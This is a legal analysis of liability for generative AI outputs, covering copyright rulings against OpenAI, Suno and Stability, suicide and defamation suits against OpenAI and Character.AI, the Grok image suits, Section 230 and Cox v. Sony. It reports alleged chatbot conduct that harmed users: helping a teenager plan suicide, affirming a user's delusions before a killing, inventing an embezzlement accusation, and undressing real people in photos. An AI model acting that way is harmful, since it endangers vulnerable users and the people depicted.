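| Evidence of memorisation | Lyrics produced in answer to simple questions | None for any specific work |
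| Does the model contain copies? | Yes | No |
| Responsibility for outputs | OpenAI | Not decided, because Getty dropped the claim |
| Appeal | Pending in August 2026 | Pending in May 2026 |

The two judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because GEMA proved memorisation and Getty did not try to. Smith might have ruled differently on a model that reproduced whole songs. But the courts still disagree about what counts as storage. Mills & Reeve explain that Stable Diffusion may produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on, although its weights do not store those images. If a simple prompt had produced such an image, the Munich judges would probably have treated it as proof that the model contained the original.

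In December 2025, Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal the High Court of Justice's ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The Court of Appeal must decide whether an "infringing copy" has to contain an actual copy of the work. In a passage quoted by Tobitt, Smith wrote that this question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for software in general. OpenAI has also appealed, and its case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*.

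The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose system generates music. According to CMS, Suno argued that its outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts. The court disagreed because Suno had designed, trained and operated the models and so controlled the system that made the songs. It also applied American law to the training in the United States and rejected fair use. JUVE Patent reports that the court distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because users there had not received the original works. The court also found that offering the model to the public was a separate infringement. The Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) bars Suno from offering the model in Germany, either alone or through a music application.

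The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, may leave open whether a model is itself a copy. In November 2026 one of its advisers, Szpunar, considered a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google's Gemini had reused its news articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) calls this the first generative AI case to reach it. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. But he thought Gemini could infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it fetched articles from the web and reused them in its answers, a kind of copying that does not depend on memorisation.

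### Who made the copy?

American courts have not settled who makes a copied output. Since *Netcom*, they have mostly held a company directly liable only if the company itself caused the particular copy. The most favourable precedent for AI companies is a 2008 Second Circuit decision about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on computers it owned and ran. The court held that the customer who pressed the button, not Cablevision, made the recording. That decision binds the New York judge hearing the newspapers' claims against OpenAI.

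A chatbot user presses a button too, but a Cablevision customer chose a programme that a broadcaster was already sending out. Someone who asks for the words of a song supplies only its title, and the company's system produces every word of the answer. The analogy is much stronger when a user pastes in an article and asks for it back with the spelling corrected. The Times's examples fall in between, because the newspaper typed the start of each article and the model supplied the rest.

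Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, considered similar claims by Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and more than 40 other media brands. OpenAI asked him to dismiss six of Ziff Davis's nine claims, but did not challenge the claim that outputs directly infringe copyright. It did contest the claim that it had distributed articles stripped of details such as the author's name. OpenAI argued that only Ziff Davis's lawyers and experts had obtained these copies, and that showing text on a screen is not distribution.

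Stein let the claim continue. He reasoned that if ChatGPT had produced the articles for Ziff Davis, it had plausibly produced them for other people. He also pointed to the allegation that OpenAI's terms of use transfer ownership of outputs to users, which would go beyond displaying them. That allegation counts against the argument that users make the outputs, since a company does not normally transfer ownership of something to the person who made it. OpenAI can answer that its terms assign only whatever rights it has, "if any".

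The film studios' case against Midjourney, an image generator, centres on outputs. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, Warner Bros. followed in September, and the court in Los Angeles combined the suits in November. Warner alleges that Midjourney "directly reproduces, publicly displays, and distributes" its characters, and its complaint includes pictures of Batman and Bugs Bunny that the system made on request. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* expects Midjourney to say that it is a passive tool and its users initiate the copying. The article considers the claim of direct infringement stronger for training, in which users play no part.

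*Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that lawyers disagreed about who is responsible for outputs. "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work," said Robert Rosenberg, who compared the service to selling subscriptions to an infringing machine. Randall McCarthy objected that a user may go on to change the picture, and that nobody infringes before they have finished painting. An unlicensed copy can infringe even if its owner later alters it, which weakens his objection.

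A court could also hold both responsible. The subscriber chose Batman and Midjourney's system drew him, so the picture would not exist without both. This seems the most natural description of many outputs. If a court decides that only the user made the copy, the studios have to rely on secondary liability, which the Supreme Court narrowed in March 2026. Who made the copy therefore matters more now than when the studios sued. No US court had reached a final decision on liability in a generative AI case as of July 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*.

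### The safeguards agreement in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Some copyright owners have obtained concessions without waiting for a ruling. In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic because Claude reproduced their lyrics, and they asked for an injunction while the case continued. The two sides settled the part of that request about outputs. Anthropic agreed to maintain its existing safeguards, apply them to new models, and investigate if the publishers report that a safeguard has failed.

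The agreement made it harder for the publishers to get the rest of the injunction. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains that their evidence of damage to their reputation came mainly from Claude's outputs, which the agreement already covered. In March 2025 the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on lyrics, partly because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm.

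The safeguards later helped the publishers, who alleged that Anthropic's filters analysed prompts and answers and so had alerted the company when users obtained lyrics. Loeb & Loeb report that the judge found it plausible that Anthropic knew of specific infringements and let the contributory claim go ahead. The ruling echoes *Stratton Oakmont*. A company that checks its outputs learns of problems that a careless company misses, and a plaintiff can use that knowledge against it.

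### The ChatGPT logs

The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI also wanted to know how often ordinary users received copied text. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those already saved.

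In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI said 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and proposed searching the sample and handing over only the relevant ones. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He distinguished the logs from secretly recorded phone calls because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

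### Injury claims against the maker of an output

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to stop taking a blood thinner, and she has a stroke. If the company is the maker of that advice, she can sue it for its own wrong. She doesn't need a theory of secondary liability, which would hardly fit her case because she is the victim and no third party has done anything wrong. In copyright, by contrast, the user who typed the prompt may be an infringer whom the company helped. Secondary liability matters in injury law mainly when a user harms another person, for example in a shooting.

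Being the maker exposes the company to less legal risk in her case than in GEMA's. Direct infringement requires no fault, so once the Munich court had found that OpenAI made unlicensed copies, GEMA had nearly won. The woman still has to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, and that the advice caused her stroke. Even in the Munich case, GEMA lost its claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

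The finding could help her more with Section 230, which does not protect a company that helped to create the information. She would not have to show that the company was the only maker, so the answer "both" would be enough. The company's argument may be strongest when the chatbot merely quotes a web page it has just fetched, as in the Hungarian case, because someone else wrote those words.

The Munich court's exception for provoked outputs does not carry over easily to dangerous outputs. If a teenager gets suicide instructions by pretending to research a novel, the company will say he provoked the answer. But a product's maker can be liable for misuse it should have foreseen, and AI companies have known for years that users invent such stories. In most states, the user's own fault reduces the damages or, if it is great enough, defeats the claim. A jury can therefore divide responsibility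 between the user and the company, while a copyright court looking for a single maker of the copy has to choose one of them.

Copyright safeguards can also become evidence in injury suits. A lyrics filter, for example, would at least prove that a company can inspect conversations before its chatbot answers. The studios have already made the reverse argument, that Midjourney could block their characters because it already blocked "adult content" and "gore". If a company adds a safeguard after someone is hurt, federal evidence rules generally stop the claimant from using it to prove negligence or a defect, but they allow it as proof that the safeguard was feasible if the company disputes that.

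### Published weights and hosted services

If a model is itself a copy, a developer that publishes the weights distributes another copy with each download, whereas a company that runs a service may keep its only copies on its own servers. Taylor Wessing (2026) point out that in the Getty case, Stable Diffusion's weights entered the UK only with the downloadable version, because the servers for the web version were abroad. So even if Getty wins its appeal, Stability could still be free to offer the web version. A service is more exposed to liability in Germany, at least if it uses German servers. Reed Smith report that under the Suno judgment, songs memorised in models on those servers are infringing copies.

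Injury law usually doesn't treat a model's mere existence as a wrong. A model that could explain how to make a poison has injured nobody until someone uses the explanation. Images of child sexual abuse may be an exception, because possessing them is itself a crime. If an image generator had memorised such a picture, a prosecutor could use the Munich court's reasoning to argue that anyone who possessed the weights possessed the picture. Courts would probably be cautious, since thousands of people might have downloaded the model without knowing what was in it.

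The distinction between model and output matters in a different way to people injured by a downloaded model. Among the Munich court's reasons for calling OpenAI the maker were that it chose the training data, designed the model and operated the system. The first two apply equally to a developer that publishes weights, but the third does not, because the person who downloaded the model operates it. The developer is in much the same position as Sony after it had sold a Betamax. An injured person would have to find fault with the model as released, and the developer could blame whoever later removed its safeguards. A company that hosts its own model keeps control of it and usually has records of the outputs each user received.

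### Using the log orders in injury suits

It is unclear whether any injured person's lawyers have used the ChatGPT log orders. Lawyers do not normally file their document requests with the court, so the public record would show such use only if the parties disputed it in court. The orders require OpenAI to meet obligations to the plaintiffs in the copyright cases and do not give other claimants access to anything.

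They could still be useful in two situations. A person who died may have deleted conversations that OpenAI had to preserve in the summer of 2025, and the family could ask for them. Lawyers might also want a sample of other users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers to people in distress. Stein's reasoning about privacy would support that request, but conversations about suicide are far more sensitive than requests for newspaper articles, so a judge might allow only a smaller sample.

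Many families will not need the orders to get the conversations, because they can read them on the dead person's phone. But the phone will not show whether OpenAI's systems flagged the danger or what its employees did about it, and the copyright plaintiffs had little reason to ask for records of either.

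## 2023 to 2026: the first suits over injury and defamation by chatbots

The first American suits over false or dangerous chatbot answers date from 2023. By November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits and six defamation suits. A year later, one judge in San Francisco was handling 33 suits against OpenAI. Judges have decided very little. OpenAI won one of the two most informative rulings, and a bereaved mother won most of the other. Both rulings came in the same week of May 2025.

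### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The real suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl, who sat on the group's board, soon established that the story was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for libel in Georgia.

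Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since Riehl had seen ChatGPT's notice that it could not open his link and OpenAI warned users about errors. She also found no evidence of fault, because OpenAI had worked to reduce false answers and Walters had not shown what a more careful company would have done. Finally, Walters admitted he had lost nothing.

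None of this would have helped OpenAI against a claim for direct copyright infringement, which requires neither fault nor actual loss. But the facts in *Walters* were unusually good for OpenAI, because the only person who read the accusation knew the subject and didn't believe it. A builder would have a much better case if he lost a contract because a customer believed a chatbot's false claim that he had been convicted of fraud.

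### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies, founded by two former Google engineers, runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with the Daenerys chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

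In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the companies asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. In deciding that request, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she let nearly all of the claims continue.

Conway first had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, but a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as one in a case where it had allegedly distracted a driver who hit the plaintiff. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's complaints about the app's design, such as the lack of an age check and the human mannerisms of its characters, but not for her complaints about the ideas the characters expressed.

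The negligence claim required a duty of care. Under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions, and Conway held that releasing the app could have created such a risk. She did not accept the other proposed basis for a duty, that the company had taken Sewell into its custody as a hospital does with a patient.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment gave users a right to receive the characters' words. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that it is wrong. The criticism has some force because her reasoning relies on one justice's speculation about AI in *Moody v. NetChoice*, but she left the question open for a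 later stage of the case. OpenAI is now relying on the First Amendment in a Florida shooting suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Google had not released the app, so Garcia needed other theories to hold Google liable. One was that Google had supplied a component, the underlying language model. Another was aiding and abetting, which in Florida requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned about the dangers of such models, and that Google had provided computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. Conway contrasted these services with those in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, where the platforms had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else.

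Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits. Garcia and the companies announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's decision. Her order does not bind other judges, but other plaintiffs have learned from it how to word a complaint.

### *Raine* and the San Francisco cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and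 negligence.

OpenAI answered that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Metz reported for Bloomberg that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, criticised OpenAI for arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use, when he had been "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The misuse defence is weaker because OpenAI could easily have foreseen that a teenager would tell a chatbot about his despair.

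More families sued in November 2025. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases, with OpenAI's support and over the Raines' objection. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all 12, including the Raines' earlier case, until a new judge took charge. Microsoft is also a defendant. The plaintiffs' motion covered eight cases, five of which involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the motion, the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its habit of agreeing with users and its constant availability. Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and in August he approved the lawyers who will lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team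 for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI calls it a service, and strict product liability would not apply to a service. If OpenAI wins that point, the families will still have their negligence claims, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

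One of the 12 cases concerns the killing of someone who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued separately in federal court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case or pause it for the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* gives the background to both suits.

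Some claimants are asking for more than damages. A woman whose former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her persuaded another San Francisco judge to order OpenAI to keep his account suspended for about three weeks, until a fuller hearing (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). She did not have to prove that OpenAI was liable to get the order.

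*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta had just settled. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, announced three more private suits in San Francisco.

### The mushroom book

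The argument over whether a chatbot is a product goes back to a lawsuit over a book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. In 1988 Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng relied on it when they picked wild mushrooms to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had distributed the book in the United States but had not written or edited it.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The court said that product liability can cover a book's paper and print, so a reader poisoned by toxic ink could sue, but that other bodies of law, including libel, negligence and copyright, govern its ideas and expression. It feared that authors and publishers would keep useful ideas to themselves if they had to pay for every mistake, however careful they had been. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no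 duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

After several plane crashes, courts had held that an aeronautical chart with wrong information was a defective product. The Ninth Circuit distinguished those cases, saying that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom book was like a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

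People can use a chatbot like a reference book or more like an instrument. Someone who asks ChatGPT which mushrooms are edible is using it much as Winter used the encyclopedia. But if they upload a photograph of a mushroom and ask whether to eat it, they would expect an answer about that particular mushroom, as they would expect a reading from an instrument.

The case of Mathias Habib, one of the 33, is harder. He was a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had been reading about Marcus Aurelius. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT brought up dark existential ideas unprompted. This part of the complaint comes close to calling a volume of Seneca a defective product, which no court would do. But a book can't detect that its reader is in danger,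 so the comparison doesn't fit another of the family's allegations, that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

Conway's way of separating design from ideas will not settle such cases. She wrote that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". The mushroom book likewise could injure readers only because nobody had checked it properly, yet the Ninth Circuit still treated that as a complaint about ideas. A narrower test would be whether the company could fix the defect without deciding which ideas are acceptable. Adding an age check would pass, as would making a model less inclined to agree with whatever a user believes, since that change applies to every subject, but banning gloomy philosophy would not.

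*Winter* does not bind California's state courts, and even a judge who followed it closely might let the negligence claims continue. Putnam only distributed someone else's book, whereas OpenAI trained the system that composes the answers. OpenAI therefore has at least as much control over those answers as an editor has over an author's manuscript, and it can intervene during the conversation.

### The Grok suits

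Around the end of 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had it alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or undressed. Musk promoted the trend for a time, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

Women shown in such images brought a proposed class action in California. The rulings so far have been procedural. In July 2026 a judge let the women remain anonymous because they reasonably feared retaliation (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI feeds abusive outputs back into Grok's training (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).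 If that is true, xAI used the images itself and could not answer that part of the claim by blaming the users who requested them.

xAI has nevertheless begun to blame users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls it the first such case and notes that people suing xAI blame the company instead. A court could accept both positions, finding that the man broke the law and xAI's terms and that xAI was careless to offer an image editor that would do what he asked.

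On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon also sued over Grok. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), both states allege that the companies behind Grok misled consumers about safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Claims about misleading statements have an advantage because the company undoubtedly made the statements itself.

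### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 does not protect a company that helped to create the information at issue, so a chatbot company has to show that someone else supplied the harmful words. If the statute did protect chatbot companies, most of these suits could fail, as Kenneth Zeran's did.

A chatbot developer seeking immunity under Section 230 could argue that its output came from the people who wrote the training data. The best precedent for this argument is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his name and found a snippet in which the words "indecency with a child" ran into the title of his unrelated lawsuit. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, even though its software had created the misleading impression by trimming the text. A defender of immunity can argue that a language model is a more elaborate way of rearranging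 what other people wrote. But every word of Google's snippet came from an identifiable page, while nobody had ever written the chatbot's claim that Walters embezzled money.

The company could also argue that the user is responsible for the content. That would not have worked in *Walters*, where Riehl asked for a summary and accused nobody. The argument looks more promising for Grok, whose users requested the pictures. But under *Roommates.com*, responsibility depends on who contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The user typically supplied an ordinary photograph, and Grok's system drew the naked body. Character.AI's custom characters are also a mixed case, because users write a name and a description for them, but Garcia alleged that the characters' behaviour depends mainly on the company's programming and training data.

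One of the closest cases to a ruling on whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies is *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), though it concerns advertising. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements that used his face to promote scams, alleging that Meta's tools had helped to put the advertisements together. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because it was a disputed question of fact whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to the content. A chatbot company would find it harder to call its system neutral, because its users supply less of the content than advertisers do.

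Both sides also make policy arguments. Supporters of immunity fear that without it, companies will stop their chatbots from discussing medicine, suicide or living people at all, and that small developers will not survive the litigation costs. Wilkinson had similar fears in *Zeran*, and Craigslist's closure of its personal ads suggests that they are realistic. Opponents argue that Section 230 normally lets the victim sue the person who wrote the post, whereas the victim would have nobody to sue if it covered accusations invented by a chatbot.

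Lawmakers and judges have mostly leaned against immunity. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the statute, have said that it does not cover generative AI, but courts give little weight to what legislators say decades later. At the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poems and polemics would not be protected. This was only a remark, and no appeals court appears to have decided the question. The case against immunity is considerably stronger on the statute's text alone, except where a chatbot quotes or closely summarises a source.

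### Why companies seldom ask for a ruling

*Walters* and *Garcia* would have been good test cases for Section 230, but neither OpenAI nor Character Technologies sought dismissal under it. OpenAI did list the statute among its defences in *Raine*. That commits it to very little, because defendants usually list every defence they might want later and can lose those they leave out. Asking a judge to dismiss the case under Section 230 is riskier, since a refusal could give other plaintiffs an opinion to cite.

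The companies have not explained their reasons, so any account of them is partly guesswork. In *Walters*, OpenAI had easier ways to win. Claiming Section 230 immunity in 2023 would also have embarrassed the company, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that year that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI.

The First Amendment may be another reason. TikTok lost its Section 230 protection in the Blackout Challenge case because the court treated its feed as TikTok's own speech. A chatbot company that claimed its chatbot's output as its own protected speech would risk the same result. Character Technologies avoided this by relying on its users' right to listen, an argument that does not require identifying the speaker.

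### New text or someone else's information?

Copyright suits give AI companies one more reason to hesitate before invoking Section 230. When authors sue, a company argues that its model writes new text and does not copy theirs. To claim immunity under Section 230, it must argue that the text is someone else's information, and a plaintiff could quote its copyright defense to dispute that.

In the consolidated New York copyright cases, OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe, arguing that they had not shown the outputs were similar enough to their books. The plaintiffs include George R.R. Martin, who wrote the novels behind *Game of Thrones*. Stein refused in October 2025. He found that a summary of Martin's work captured its feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original", according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss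 Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025).

The contradiction is weaker than it looks, partly because copyright protects expression but not facts, while Section 230 refers to "information". Suppose a blog falsely reports that a dentist has lost her licence, and a chatbot repeats the claim in different words. The chatbot's company can consistently say that it copied none of the blogger's expression and that the blogger provided the information.

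The opposite combination is also possible. The chatbot used by Sewell, a Florida teenager, imitated a character Martin had created, so Martin might have had a copyright claim over it. But it would be absurd to conclude that Martin had provided the messages it sent.

Outputs also differ from one another, and a company may describe each one accurately without contradicting itself.

| Output | Is it a copy? | Did someone else provide the information? |
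|---|---|---|
| A false news story repeated word for word | Yes | Yes |
| The same story in different words | Probably not | Arguably |
| An invented accusation, as in *Walters* | No | No |
| A reply to a suicidal user | Usually not | Usually not |

An AI company would like to answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, but only the reworded story gives it a realistic chance of doing both. For the conversations in *Garcia* and *Raine*, the description that helps the company in copyright cases is probably accurate, but it leaves little for Section 230 to protect.

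Under the doctrine of judicial estoppel, a court could hold a company to what it said in a copyright case. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court said that judges should consider whether the two positions clearly conflict, whether an earlier court accepted the first one, and whether the change would give the party an unfair advantage. Stein rejected OpenAI's argument about similarity, so OpenAI gained no advantage from it that a later court would need to undo. Anthropic did persuade Alsup that training is transformative, partly because Claude produces new writing. But his ruling concerned the purpose of training, and it could not be held against OpenAI, which was not a party. Estoppel would require a company to win a copyright case by arguing that a certain kind of output was entirely its system's creation, and then to claim immunity for the same kind of output, which no company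 seems to have done yet.

Court rules also let a defendant plead inconsistent defences, even within a single case. The more likely harm is to the defendant's credibility. A judge deciding whether a model composes or merely passes on information may be influenced by how its maker describes the technology in copyright suits brought by authors.

### Copyright in the court papers

Conway cited no copyright cases in her discussion of speech, products, duty, and aiding and abetting. She relied on decisions about video games, *Dungeons & Dragons*, the Lyft app, social media and banks that handled money for fraudsters. The closest she came to copyright was *Taamneh*, which concerns aiding terrorism under a federal statute but draws on the common law. The petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases doesn't cite any copyright decisions either, though there was little reason to cite them in a procedural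 document.

This is to be expected under the rules on precedent. Garcia's claims depended on Florida law, so a Florida decision about an app was more useful to her than a federal one about file-sharing. The order in her case also came before *Cox v. Sony*, so it is no evidence of whether judges will borrow from that decision.

The complaint in *Raine* does mention copyright, but in an argument that doesn't need a copyright precedent. It alleges that OpenAI uses its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

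The 377 flagged messages are the family's best answer to the objection that danger is harder to recognise than song lyrics. They suggest that the software had detected the danger but that OpenAI had not connected it to anything that would stop the conversation. This argument is weaker if the same software often flags novelists, nurses and students writing about suicide. If it flags thousands of them for every person at risk, ending every flagged conversation would interrupt many people who were in no danger, and a jury would have to weigh that harm against the deaths that might be prevented.

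## March 2026: the Supreme Court limits liability for what users do

The families in San Francisco mostly blame OpenAI for what its own system told their relatives. Other plaintiffs want a company to pay for what one of its users did. The Supreme Court decided three such cases between 2023 and 2026, involving alleged wrongdoing by terrorists, gun dealers and people sharing music, and the companies won all three.

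### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

On 1 January 2017, an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. American relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute on aiding and abetting international terrorism. They alleged that the group used the platforms to recruit members and raise money, that the platforms' algorithms promoted its posts, and that the companies knew this but removed too little of its content.

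The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies in May 2023. Justice Clarence Thomas held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The platforms had treated Islamic State like their billion-plus other users, and the relatives did not allege that the companies had encouraged or advised the group. The relatives could show only a remote connection between the platforms and this attack. Thomas added that they had identified no legal duty for a communications service to cut off customers who misused it.

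### *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*

Mexico has one gun shop, and its government says that up to 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers, mostly for negligence, arguing that they had not taken reasonable care to keep their guns away from traffickers.

A federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with guns. It makes an exception for a company that knowingly violates a law on gun sales, including by aiding and abetting someone else's violation. Mexico therefore argued that the manufacturers had knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers.

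The argument failed, again unanimously, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan explained that aiding and abetting usually concerns a specific wrongful act. A defendant can be liable for assisting a whole category of crime only if its help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act rarely counts unless the defendant had an independent duty to act. An ordinary merchant is not liable just because it knows that some customers will misuse its goods. Mexico had not named the rogue dealers, and the manufacturers sold to wholesalers rather than directly to dealers.

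Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. The pharmacy sold him at least 300 times as much as an average doctor needed. It offered him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. A company that merely sold to him on its usual terms would have been in a much stronger position.

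Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting only because the statute blocked its negligence claims. The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers had been careless. AI companies would need a similar statute to get the same protection.

### The $1 billion verdict against Cox

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Record labels hired MarkMonitor to find people sharing music illegally and trace them to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

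Cox warned a subscriber after the second of these notices, cut off access after further ones until the subscriber responded, and then suspended service until the subscriber phoned and listened to a warning. After 13 notices it could terminate the account, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in the period at issue, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified. The labels pointed to statements by Cox employees who did not want to act on the notices because the company would lose revenue.

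A Virginia jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion in statutory damages, just under $100,000 a work. Cox could not use the DMCA safe harbour because a court had already held that it had not reasonably implemented a policy of terminating repeat infringers. The Fourth Circuit rejected the jury's finding of vicarious liability but upheld its finding of contributory liability, reasoning that a company is culpable if it supplies a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe.

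### What the majority decided

On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. One is to show inducement, as in *Grokster*, where the provider actively encourages infringement through specific acts. The other is to show that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

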